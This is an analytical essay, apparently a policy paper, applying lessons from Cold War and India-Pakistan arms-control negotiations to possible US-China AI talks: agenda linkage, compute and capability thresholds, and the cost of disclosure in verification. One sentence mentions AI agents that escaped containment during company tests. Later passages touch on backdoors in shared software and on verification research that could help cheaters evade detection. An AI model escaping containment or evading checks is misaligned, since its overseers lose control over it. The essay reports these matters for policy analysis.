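The Nuclear and Space Talks, which the United States and the Soviet Union opened in Geneva in 1985, covered long-range missiles, medium-range missiles and space weapons. They dealt with arms limits rather than confidence-building measures, but they are still a useful test because Moscow tried to settle the same subject first as part of a package and then separately. The Soviet Union wanted to stop the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's missile defence research programme, and tied missile cuts to limits on it. *Milestones*, a State Department history, reports no significant progress on any part of the talks in the year that followed, as Moscow kept insisting on linkage and Washington kept its programme.

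Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came close to a far-reaching deal at Reykjavik in October 1986. They agreed on a worldwide limit of 100 warheads each on longer-range intermediate missiles, with none in Europe, but the summit broke up over the Strategic Defense Initiative. Some Soviet officials then hinted that a separate missile agreement was possible. Within days a Soviet spokesman ruled it out, saying "we cannot divide this package", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Bars Separate Euromissile Pact*.

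That position lasted about four months. In February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, visited Moscow. Documents in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty 1987-2019* (2019) show that American visitors told Soviet officials the package was blocking progress and urged them to negotiate on each subject separately. In a Politburo discussion also published by the Archive, one speaker thought that to "untie the package" would make the greatest impression on world opinion. Yegor Ligachev, a senior member, argued that the Soviet Union could cut its medium-range missiles without weakening its defence.

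On 28 February the Soviet negotiator Yuli Vorontsov gave his American counterpart, Max Kampelman, a paper that now offered to remove Europe's medium-range missiles from the package and sign a separate agreement on them without delay. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* reproduces the paper. Reagan welcomed the offer in a statement on 3 March (Reagan Library, 1987), saying it removed a serious obstacle and matched an understanding he and Gorbachev had reached in 1985.

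Limits on SDI had the same effect as the third subject in the earlier example, which eliminated the zone of agreement. Reagan valued the programme more than anything the Soviet Union was offering for it. When Moscow dropped its demand for those limits, it gave up a means of pressure that had not worked, and both governments could benefit from an agreement on missiles.

Separating the subjects still left a lot to negotiate. American officials counted about a dozen unresolved issues, including whether the agreement should cover shorter-range missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obstacles to Missile Pact Remain*. In a second statement, on 27 March, held by the Reagan Library, Reagan complained that Soviet negotiators now wanted to move those missiles into separate talks. This time the Americans wanted the subjects together because they feared that banning one class of missile would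 achieve little if the other side could keep a class with a slightly shorter range. The leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which covered both classes, in December 1987 at the Washington summit described in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

Shorter-range missiles could serve some of the same military purposes as the missiles under negotiation, so leaving them out would have opened a loophole. SDI was strategically connected to missile cuts, but the two governments could remove medium-range missiles from Europe without agreeing on space defences.

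### India and Pakistan: eight subjects and one attack

India and Pakistan agreed on a "composite dialogue" in 1997. The Indian think tank IDSA lists its eight subjects:

- peace and security, including confidence-building measures
- Jammu and Kashmir, the territory that both countries claim
- the Siachen glacier
- the Wullar Barrage, or Tulbul navigation project
- Sir Creek, a disputed coastal boundary
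- terrorism and drug trafficking
- economic and commercial cooperation
- friendly exchanges

Pakistan wanted Kashmir on the agenda and India wanted terrorism on it. *The Composite Dialogue between India and Pakistan* describes the process as a compromise that let them discuss all their disputes at the same time. The two countries assigned the subjects to different officials. According to Business Standard's *Timeline of dialogue process between India, Pakistan*, India's defence secretary was to handle Siachen, the water resources secretary the navigation project, and the home secretary terrorism.

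After a long interruption, the two governments resumed the dialogue in June 2004 and completed four rounds by 2008. They could make progress on one subject while another was stuck. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau reports that negotiators narrowed their differences over giving advance notice of ballistic missile tests, while on Kashmir they agreed only to carry the process forward. Foreign ministers reviewed the fourth round in Islamabad in May 2008.

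On 26 November 2008 gunmen attacked Mumbai, killing 166 people. DW reports that India suspended all the talks, and that investigators later found the attackers had planned the operation from Pakistan. India at first required Pakistan to act against those responsible. Ranjan (2022) recounts in *India Pakistan Composite Dialogue* that India eased this condition after the two countries' leaders met in Bhutan in April 2010 and Pakistan took limited action. The foreign ministers met in July 2011 for the first high-level talks on security and confidence-building since the attack, according to the Arms Control Association. Pakistan's minister, Hina Rabbani Khar, said she wanted the process to be "uninterrupted and uninterruptible".

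The eight-subject calculation fits this case poorly, even though the talks did stop. A package with a 0.43 chance of surviving each year would have only about a 3% chance of lasting four years, and this one lasted more than four. An outside shock stopped it, rather than deadlock on individual subjects, and the shock was so severe that India might have suspended even a dialogue on missile tests alone. The case shows more clearly that linking subjects can interrupt useful technical work. Officials discussing exercises, trade and water had to stop along with everyone else because the agenda had no rule protecting their meetings in a crisis.

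India and Pakistan kept a broad agenda when they tried again. In early 2011 they agreed to discuss the same eight subjects, though The Hindu noted that they avoided the name "composite dialogue". They announced another restart in December 2015, which India Writes interpreted as an exchange in which India accepted talks on all issues, including Kashmir, and Pakistan accepted separate discussions of terrorism between national security advisers. Even after the collapse, each government seems to have needed the other's subject on the agenda to justify talking about its own.

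### What a narrow agenda leaves out

Supporters of narrow agendas can cite the treaty that followed Reykjavik and the dialogue that stopped after Mumbai. Their advice makes most sense when both sides already want what is on the list, and less when only one side is satisfied with how things stand. The satisfied state may be happy to discuss only accidents, while the weaker or dissatisfied state may see such talks as a way for its rival to enjoy an unfair situation more safely. Khar's hope for uninterruptible talks would have meant little to Pakistan without Kashmir on the agenda.

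A similar problem could arise over AI. The American agenda leaves out chip export controls, so it needs to include some other gain for China.

Negotiating subjects as a package can also prepare one of them for a separate agreement. The Soviet paper of February 1987 described the agreement on medium-range missiles as "effectively" a "fully prepared accord". Gorbachev and Reagan had worked out its terms at Reykjavik while bargaining over a much larger deal. The package does not fully explain this progress, because the two countries had held separate talks on these missiles from 1981 to 1983 and Gorbachev had supported separate talks before Reykjavik. But by the time Moscow separated the missiles from the package, both governments knew what an agreement would look like and had a reason to want it.

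Research on civil wars suggests that settling subjects separately can work too. The University of Notre Dame's *Partial peace deals may facilitate comprehensive accords, offering roadmap for policymakers, practitioners* describes a study of 236 partial peace agreements and 42 comprehensive ones, which suggests that earlier, limited deals may make a full settlement easier. Rival states are in a different position from the parties to a civil war, and a partial deal between them still has to offer something to both.

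Negotiators can get some of the benefit of a package with less risk by linking subjects when they sign and protecting some of them from later disputes. A and B could accept drone notices and accident reports together, then agree that a dispute over one would not suspend the other. This would weaken enforcement, because either state could keep receiving what it wanted without delivering its own part. They might therefore protect only the measures they would need most in a crisis, such as a hotline, and leave the rest tied together.

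## Defining the limits of a subject

Two governments that agree to discuss advance notice of drone exercises, separately from all other subjects, still have to decide which exercises count. They must settle how large an exercise has to be, where it takes place, how early the notice comes and whether a rival may check it. Each choice can burden one side more than the other, so governments bargain over the scope of a subject much as they bargain over which subjects to discuss. Between 1975 and 1986, the 35 states of the Helsinki process bargained over the scope of a rule about notifying each other before troop exercises.

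### Helsinki: a voluntary rule with a gap in it

NATO governments went into the Helsinki talks worried about what an internal NATO paper called "ambiguity about Soviet military activities". They wanted at least a few practical measures in a section on security that otherwise consisted of declarations.

The main confidence-building measure in the Final Act of 1975 covered manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops. A state planning one would tell the others at least 21 days ahead and give its purpose, area, approximate dates and size. States could also announce smaller manoeuvres and invite observers. The text described notification as voluntary, and no state had a right to inspect another's forces.

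Geography limited the rule as much as the troop number did. On Soviet soil it applied only within 250 kilometres of the country's European borders, according to the historical introduction to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986). In September 1981, during high tension over Poland, the Soviet army held an exercise called ZAPAD-81 with about 100,000 troops, four times the threshold. The United States protested that the Soviet Union had not given notice, and the Soviet Union replied that the exercise lay outside the 250-kilometre strip, according to written answers to Congress from Robert Barry, who led the American delegation in Stockholm. His answers are printed in the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986).

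### Madrid: three years on a mandate

The same states met in Madrid from November 1980 to September 1983 and, among much other business, negotiated the mandate for a new conference on military measures. The mandate takes up only a few paragraphs of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Concluding Document of the Madrid Meeting* (1983). The new measures had to be militarily significant and politically binding, come with suitable verification, and cover the whole of Europe.

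The requirement to cover all of Europe brought in Soviet territory as far as the Ural Mountains, which closed the gap that Moscow had relied on over the ZAPAD-81 exercise. "Politically binding" meant that states could no longer treat notice as optional, although the agreement would not be a treaty. Barry said that if a state broke its word, the others could carry out inspections or suspend their own obligations.

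The verification requirement also gave Western negotiators grounds to refuse subjects they did not want. When the conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984, the Soviet Union proposed zones free of nuclear or chemical weapons and cuts in military budgets. Barry answered that these proposals fell outside the mandate because nobody could verify them.

But the mandate also referred to giving effect to the duty not to threaten or use force, and Moscow wanted a declaration on that duty. According to the U.S. Department of State, the argument between declarations and practical measures dominated the conference's first eighteen months. The final document contains both. Even though the mandate had been carefully negotiated, each side could read it as supporting its own aims.

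The mandate also set a deadline of 19 September 1986 for the talks. The text was still unfinished as that date approached, so the delegates agreed to stop the conference clock. They adopted the document on 22 September and dated it the 19th.

### Stockholm: putting numbers on the mandate

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Size that requires notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks |
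| Amphibious landings and parachute drops | Part of the 25,000 total | At least 3,000 troops |
| Foreign observers | By voluntary invitation | Required from 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for landings and drops |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 kilometres deep | Everything west of the Urals |
| Forecast of the coming year | None | By 15 November |
| Inspection | None | No right of refusal, within a yearly quota |
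| Status | Voluntary | Politically binding |

The 13,000 troops or 300 tanks counted only if they formed a division or at least two brigades or regiments. Barry thought this condition made the accord easier to verify, presumably because an outsider can recognise a division in the field more easily than count its soldiers. The tank threshold also mattered, because an army could otherwise have held a large armoured exercise with few soldiers without reporting it.

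Under these rules, an exercise with 12,000 troops and 320 tanks in two brigades required 42 days' notice but no foreign observers. If it had 18,000 troops, the host also had to invite up to two observers from every other state. An exercise with 45,000 troops was allowed only if the state had listed it in the calendar it sent out by 15 November of the previous year. For an exercise with more than 75,000, the state had to announce it a year earlier than that.

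A state that doubted another's compliance could name an area to inspect and have up to four inspectors in the country within 36 hours of asking. The inspectors then had 48 hours in the area, and the host could not delay them by disputing the reasons for the visit. Limits on this right protected the host, which had to accept only three inspections a year, and only one from any single state. It could also keep inspectors out of military installations, ships, vehicles and aircraft.

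The agreement was about surprise, but it made an exception for exercises that commanders called without warning their own troops. The state had to announce these only when they began. Barry acknowledged this loophole and said the West had asked for it because NATO wanted to practise responding to a sudden attack. To the other side, an unannounced mobilisation might also look like a sudden attack, so the agreement was weakest where a misreading could be most dangerous.

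The thresholds were the main dispute between East and West in the last three days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*. NATO accepted higher figures than it wanted, and the Soviet Union lowered its figures slightly. NATO's military advisers did not think the compromise would make much difference in practice.

Numerical limits on exercises are hard to agree on because the same limit can restrict one side more than the other. The neutral and non-aligned states proposed that no exercise should exceed five times the notification threshold, and members of Congress asked Barry about a version that also set a limit of 17 days. The ceiling would have applied to everybody, but NATO held larger exercises than the Warsaw Pact, and Barry objected that the proposal would restrict NATO while leaving the Pact's usual training alone. The conference settled on longer notice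 for the largest exercises, with no absolute ceiling.

### Why navies and air forces stayed mostly outside

The sharpest dispute over scope concerned ships and aircraft. The Madrid mandate covered activities in Europe's "adjoining sea area" and air space only if they affected security in Europe and were part of an activity within Europe that states had agreed to announce. A fleet supporting a large landing would therefore count, but not one practising alone in the Atlantic, whatever its size.

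The British minister Lord Trefgarne explained the reasoning to Parliament in February 1984 (Hansard, 1984). He said that before Madrid the allies had considered asking for notice of naval exercises, but had decided that it would be very difficult to write a workable rule that protected the alliance's security and placed a balanced burden on both sides. NATO depended on the sea to bring reinforcements from North America, so it had more to lose from a rule about fleets than the Warsaw Pact did.

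The exclusion also disadvantaged NATO. After a large Soviet exercise in the North and Norwegian Seas in April 1984, Lord Kennet asked whether Britain would now seek notice of such exercises near its coasts. Baroness Young replied that the limit on naval notice was there "at Western insistence" (Hansard, 1984).

The Soviet Union kept pressing in Stockholm for notice of independent naval and air exercises, and NATO refused to consider it. Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that the neutral states mostly accepted NATO's reading on naval exercises but were more divided about air activity. The final text mentions ships and aircraft mainly as parts of land activities. If planners expected at least 200 flights by aircraft other than helicopters during a notifiable land exercise, the notice had to cover the air forces too. Forces arriving from outside Europe became notifiable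 at 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, but the fleet that carried them did not. Moscow treated the question of independent exercises as postponed.

The states also left the agreement's geographic limits partly undefined. Baroness Young told Parliament in November 1986 that there was no internationally agreed definition of "Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals" (Hansard, 1986). She noted that the agreement did require notice of amphibious landings with at least 3,000 troops. The states thus wrote a usable rule without agreeing where Europe's seas ended.

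### The talks that stalled on a troop count

Western governments had demanded talks on troop cuts in Central Europe before Helsinki. These talks, called Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR), opened in Vienna in 1973 and closed in 1989 without an agreement. Their basic unit was the soldier, and a NATO paper (1982) on a draft agreement refers to each side's totals for ground forces and for ground and air forces combined.

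The two alliances never agreed on the starting figures. In 1976 the Warsaw Pact said it had about 805,000 ground troops in the area, but Western governments believed the true figure was more than 150,000 higher. The West wanted both alliances to come down to about 700,000. To reach that level, the Warsaw Pact would have had to cut about 105,000 troops by its own count and more than 250,000 by the Western count, so accepting the other side's figure meant accepting its view of who should give up more.

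Different definitions could explain some of a gap like this one. An army's total may or may not include soldiers who build roads, for example, or those in jobs that a rival gives to civilians. But a state could also hide troops, and outsiders could not easily tell hidden troops from a difference in definitions. In late 1985 NATO offered to start with small American and Soviet withdrawals before the two sides had agreed on the totals, but the talks still made no progress. Asked in 1986 about moving them into the Helsinki process, Barry said that he did not expect thirteen years of problems to disappear in a new forum.

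The Stockholm negotiators could agree on notification rules without agreeing on how many troops there were in Europe. To apply such a rule, a state needs to know only the size of one exercise, and an error matters only near the threshold. If one side counts 25,000 troops in the field and the other counts 30,000, both conclude that the exercise required notice. A ceiling on whole armies, by contrast, depends on an accurate total, which every disputed soldier affects.

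The comparison is imperfect because governments give up more when they cut troops than when they announce exercises. Politics also mattered. The U.S. Department of State dates the breakthrough in Stockholm to late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union showed it would accept inspections on its territory. Better drafting alone would probably not have produced that decision.

### Two naval agreements: naming acts or setting up meetings

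The navies that stayed mostly outside the Stockholm rules already had their own agreement. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their subject by listing dangerous acts. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's passing ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships or perform aerobatics over them. A ship watching another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision.

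The agreement sets no minimum distance in metres. The Soviet side favoured fixed distances and the American side did not, so they referred the question to a committee, which never settled on any. Omitting a distance makes the rule less precise but has some advantages. Two captains can easily disagree about how far apart their ships were, but less easily about whether a gun was pointing at the bridge. A fixed limit might also have encouraged crews to go right up to it.

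The agreement between Washington and Moscow barely covers submerged submarines. It requires surface ships exercising with them to show warning signals, but it has no rule for how submarines should behave when they meet. Both navies relied on keeping their submarines hidden, and such a rule could have exposed them. The risk of collision remained, and in February 1992, with the agreement still in force, an American and a Russian submarine collided in the Barents Sea.

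The two governments also did not settle where their ships had a right to sail. In February 1988, Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed but Washington said its ships had a right to pass through. The agreement could work without settling that question because the acts it banned were dangerous whoever was right about the law.

The 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement between the United States and China provides for annual meetings, working groups and special sessions about safety at sea, and it mentions topics such as communication between ships. It does not list forbidden acts. More seriously, the two governments had not agreed on what the meetings were supposed to achieve.

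IAPS takes the favourable view and uses the agreement as a model for AI talks. It argues that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and each side gets something from attending. The record gives this some support. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, but the two militaries resumed them in April 2024. A channel that can recover from such a break has some value, and officials did not have to negotiate a new one.

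Critics see the meetings as a forum for arguing about surveillance. American ships and aircraft regularly gather intelligence off China's coast, outside its territorial waters. Washington considers this lawful and wants to discuss how crews behave when they meet. Chinese officials see the surveillance itself as the danger, so they want safety talks to cover how much of it the United States should do. In April 2001, three years after the agreement, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. The meetings had not prevented the accident, and afterwards the two sides again disagreed about its cause.

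Both readings fit the facts, because the agreement has lasted as a channel for talks but has done little to settle the main dispute. Under the earlier naval agreement, both sides gained from a rule about watching safely, because in 1972 the American and Soviet navies watched each other at sea. Off the Chinese coast the surveillance was mostly American, so China had less to gain from such a rule. Even a narrow subject such as "maritime safety" broadens if one side believes that the other's normal operations are the safety problem.

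AI talks could easily repeat this. American officials may understand "AI risk" as accidents and misuse, while Chinese officials may include American military AI itself. Cyber talks have a similar gap between "cybersecurity" and "information security". IAPS proposes a dialogue whose first task is to agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents, which would at least bring the disagreement out early.

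### What could replace a troop count for AI

AI has no equivalent of the 13,000-troop threshold at which the 1986 Stockholm Document required states to give notice of military exercises. Negotiators could try to limit a subject by compute, capability, use or consequence, but each of these fails in a different way.

**Compute** is the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is the closest thing to a troop count, because it is a single number that a developer can estimate before training starts. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the European Union's AI Act of 2024 set a threshold of 10²⁵ for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. However, a fixed threshold goes out of date quickly. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two thirds every year, a model that once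 took 10²⁶ operations would take about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is below both thresholds. Developers can also distil a large model into a smaller one, or give a modest model more computing time while it works on a task. Compute is also hard to verify from outside, because satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show what its chips are calculating.

**Capability** is what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in a network. It is closer to what governments fear and covers small models with dangerous skills. But capability is measured by tests, and the results depend on who runs them and how hard they try. Two honest laboratories could disagree about the same model, much as the two alliances in Vienna disagreed about the same army. The results may also come only after training, which is too late for advance notice.

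Talks can be limited by use, meaning the purpose a system serves, such as choosing targets or warning of a missile attack. Governments already organise their ministries and military commands by purpose, so officials would know whom to ask. Biden and Xi's understanding on nuclear weapons takes this approach. It covers the decision to use those weapons and doesn't define the software. But use is hard to observe from outside, because a military can move the same model from logistics to targeting with a software update, and a rival would probably see no change.

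**Consequence** is the harm that follows, such as a power cut across a border. Governments can often see serious harm even when they can't see the software, so it is a natural trigger for a phone call. Negotiators would still have to decide how much harm requires a report. But a report triggered by harm comes too late to serve as a warning, and near misses may leave no trace outside the organisation responsible. The parties may also disagree about whether AI caused the harm.

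The table shows how each unit applies to four invented events, assuming that the "use" rule covers military operations and the "consequence" rule covers serious harm in another country.

| Event | Compute | Capability | Use | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains a huge model and keeps it in the laboratory | Covered | Covered if tests find a danger | Missed | Missed |
| An army adopts a small model with strong hacking skills | Missed | Covered | Covered | Missed until it does harm |
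| A navy exercises drones that run simple steering software | Missed | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| A basic scheduling program fails and stops trains in a neighbouring country | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered |

None of the four units covers every event, so a combination would probably work better. Stockholm's "troops or tanks" rule is a useful precedent. A rule that applied to models above a compute threshold or with a listed capability would be harder to avoid than either test alone. It would also cover more models, and the added burden would fall most heavily on governments with many leading AI companies.

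Negotiators can sometimes avoid measuring AI altogether. For the drone notices that Kahl proposed, they could require notice of any exercise with, say, 50 or more uncrewed aircraft or boats under one command in a named stretch of sea. The rule would also cover remotely piloted drones, which might annoy both navies, but the two sides would not have to argue about which drones were intelligent enough to count.

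The Incidents at Sea Agreement offers another way around the problem. A promise not to let an uncrewed vessel simulate an attack on a crewed ship restricts an act, so it applies whether the vessel runs an advanced model or an old autopilot. This method works less well in computer networks, where the victim may not see the act or know who committed it. IAPS reflects this difference by suggesting that existing defence channels, including the maritime meetings, be adapted for military AI issues "in the physical world". That phrase limits the scope to drones and ships, where the two militaries have practice in discussing encounters, and leaves hacking tools for others to discuss.

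Governments could treat civilian companies as Madrid treated navies, and agree that a company's model falls within military talks only when it forms part of a military activity the talks already cover. They would then not have to open up the whole industry. This rule would also exclude the AI agents that escaped containment during company tests in summer 2026, just as Stockholm's rules excluded a fleet exercising on its own. If both governments consider those escapes a shared danger, they need to make them a separate subject with its own limits.

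Negotiators will have to revise whatever unit they choose sooner than they revised the troop threshold. The Helsinki threshold of 25,000 troops lasted eleven years. The Madrid mandate provided for a later meeting to consider adding to it. An AI threshold might need review every year, preferably on a date fixed in advance, so that neither side has to explain why it is asking for a change.

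## What disclosure costs, and which AI subjects reveal least

A rule about drone exercises or AI accidents works only if each state tells its rival something, and the rival may use that information for other purposes. A notice meant to prevent a misunderstanding also reveals where a unit trains. An inspector who confirms that a laboratory kept a promise also sees the rest of the laboratory. Governments weigh these risks when they choose subjects for talks, and on some subjects no level of openness suits both sides.

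### How much openness a deal needs

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, study this problem in agreements that limit weapons. They argue that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why such agreements are rare, because a state could remove the fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. States refuse because the inspectors would also learn things that help an attacker. In simplified form, a deal that depends on inspections has to meet this condition:

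N ≤ S

N is the openness a deal needs, measured as the lowest chance of detection that still deters cheating. S is the most openness that is safe, measured the same way. Beyond S, inspections reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

An invented example shows where N comes from. Suppose that keeping a deal is worth 10 to a state, compared with seeing it collapse. A secret weapons programme would cost 1 and have a 20% chance of success, and the finished weapon would be worth 35 on the same scale. If the programme fails and nobody notices, the state still has the deal. When the chance of detection is t, cheating is worth:

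−1 + (0.2 × 35) + (0.8 × (1 − t) × 10) = 14 − 8t

Cheating stops being better than compliance when t reaches 0.5, so N is 0.5. If inspections become unsafe above 0.6, a deal is possible at any level between 0.5 and 0.6. Now suppose the weapon is easier to build and the programme has a 25% chance of success. The same calculation gives an N of 0.7, which is above the safe limit, so no deal is possible even though both states would gain from one.

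In this example, one state arms and another watches. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

### A treaty that worked and inspections that failed

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is Coe and Vaynman's main example of a deal with inspections. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could miss, so each side wanted inspectors on the ground. In the first round of talks, which ended in 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". Soviet officials feared that inspectors would study missiles the treaty did not ban. American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

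In the second round the Americans asked for access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged that inspectors would catch enough. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had resisted inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. N had not fallen much, but both governments now thought S was high enough.

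Iraq between 1991 and 2003 is the opposite case. N was high, because Iraq had come close to a nuclear weapon before the Gulf War, had hidden much of the work and still had the scientists. But the office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces large enough to hide weapons work. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at the most sensitive sites, which senior American officials took as proof of guilt.

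Coe and Vaynman even claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off, which is hard to establish. Researchers cannot measure N or S directly and must infer them from archives once they know how the talks ended, so the condition is better at explaining past failures than at predicting new ones.

States can avoid the problem when they can see enough from outside. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow such large ships being built. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Britain opposed the inspections this would have required, partly because they would show how few supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

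### Where AI and cyber tools fall

Software tends to both raise N and lower S. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) grades 24 weapon technologies on two properties that explain why. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. If the two look alike, a state can pass off violations as civilian use, so its rival needs closer inspections. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology will probably see secrets unrelated to the deal.

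| | Military and civilian uses look different | Military and civilian uses look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles | Nuclear technology: close inspections, at a tolerable risk |
| Many uses | Warships: spying or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons and recent drones: the "dead zone" |

Vaynman and Volpe place cyber weapons in the dead zone from 1969 to 2020. They do not grade AI, because their list leaves out technologies that only improve other weapons, but they expect it to fall in the dead zone too, since a rival could tell military AI systems from civilian ones only by looking deep into their code. They conclude that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

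The evidence doesn't fully support that forecast. Only five technologies fall in the dead zone, and states did reach one agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, although it has serious verification problems. Technologies can also change category. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 partly because military rockets and space rockets looked alike, but by the early 1970s the military ones sat in underground silos and analysts could tell them apart. AI might change category too, though military and civilian software seem less likely than rockets to become visibly different.

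Politics, as well as technology, can affect whether rivals limit their arms. Vaynman has since argued that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make them more willing to do so, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest states should manage behaviour rather than capabilities, as the American and Soviet navies did when they banned dangerous acts at sea. The drawback is that a state can respond only after the damage has happened.

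### Why confidence-building measures need less proof

Coe and Vaynman's condition concerns limits on weapons, and it applies only loosely to confidence-building measures. A state that secretly builds a banned missile may gain a lot, while a state that fails to announce a drone exercise usually gains little. In the invented example, suppose breaking the promise could win the state only 5 instead of 35. Even with nobody checking, cheating would then be worth at most 8 and keeping the promise would still be worth 10, so N would be zero. This is probably why governments in the dead zone for arms control can still agree on hotlines and notices.

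However, a measure that needs almost no proof in peacetime may need a great deal in a crisis, when secrets are also most valuable. If one state's software accidentally damaged another's power grid, the first state would say that the software had malfunctioned. A state that had attacked on purpose would have good reason to say the same. The victim would therefore want evidence, such as a record of the software's actions, and that record might show how the software got into the network and which weaknesses it used.

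Even in voluntary reports, a state can safely disclose only so much, because, as Coe and Vaynman note, a rival can draw unintended conclusions from them. One notice of a drone exercise reveals little, but five years of notices would show how often each unit trains, and a sudden gap might suggest that a unit had moved.

### Four risks and four kinds of safety work

Technical work on AI safety raises the same problem in a different form, since the people doing it exchange methods and sometimes access to systems. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, separate four risks:

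- The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
- It could help the rival in particular to catch up or move ahead.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI. To estimate what AI hackers could do to a country's power grid, for instance, researchers need to know the grid's weak points.
- It could give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that the two sides write together.

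The researchers then consider how much each risk affects four areas of work. Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and good practices. Infrastructure is the shared hardware and software that safety researchers use, and evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

| Area | Advancing AI generally | Helping the rival | Exposing secrets | Opening a way to do harm |
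|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if the claims are already known | Possible, especially about chips and data centres | Hidden flaws that let a state fake compliance |
| Protocols | Very unlikely | Minimal | Little, if the text stays general | No direct route, but states may bend standards their way |
| Infrastructure | Possible, since the tools have many uses | Possible, but partners would probably notice | Depends on whether it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or backdoors |
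| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Serious for methods that draw out a model's full ability | Serious for subjects such as hacking | Serious if partners get access to models |

Protocols reveal little because the parties write down what they already know. They wouldn't need access to a rival's model to agree on what counts as an AI incident, who should hear about it and what level of risk is unacceptable. They could also set standards for protecting model weights from theft while keeping their own defences secret. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often push for standards that suit themselves.

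The argument for verification is that it mostly tests claims already made rather than uncovering new facts. Developing the methods jointly also gives each government more faith in them, because its own experts helped to build them. To guard against hidden flaws, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find weaknesses.

Verification seems to have a smaller advantage than protocols as a subject that reveals little. Researchers who design checks for AI chips may need to know a lot about the chips, and a backdoor in a verification tool could defeat its purpose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) mentions a further risk, that published research on verification could help a cheater avoid detection. Developing a method together also reveals much less than using it. Inspectors inside a working data centre may see its security systems,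 which brings back the conflict between N and S.

These grades are the expert judgement of 22 researchers, who reasoned from examples and did not measure how much any past project had leaked or helped a rival. They also did not compare the benefits of the four areas, and they say governments need not avoid the two harder ones.

Other experts are more hopeful about evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Bucknall and colleagues in its list of areas where rivals could gain from working together, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety, but the list includes some risk evaluations alongside verification and standards. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations. Much of this difference probably depends on which dangers the tests cover.

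### Why joint tests for biological or cyber danger are harder

To find out whether a model could help someone release a pathogen or break into a power company, American and Chinese experts would need realistic tasks and a way to recognise correct answers. Both the tasks and the means of checking answers may draw on knowledge that each government keeps secret. A hacking test modelled on real networks, for example, could show a rival where those networks are weak.

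Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, or they may miss a danger. The techniques for this can also improve the model in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which raised performance on many tasks and was later built into some models by their developers. A reliable score would also help a government that wanted a dangerous model, because its engineers could see whether each change had brought them closer. If the partners run the tests together, one may need special access to the other's models and computers.

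A joint test for false or biased answers avoids most of these problems, but it would do little to prevent a war. A middle option is to discuss how to make tests reliable without sharing the dangerous tests themselves. Experts could compare ways of checking whether a model scored well only because the questions had been in its training data. The Straits Times reported in 2026 that the United States and China planned to share testing methods. The risks would vary greatly depending on which of these approaches the two governments have in mind.

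### When a leader gains by telling a rival something

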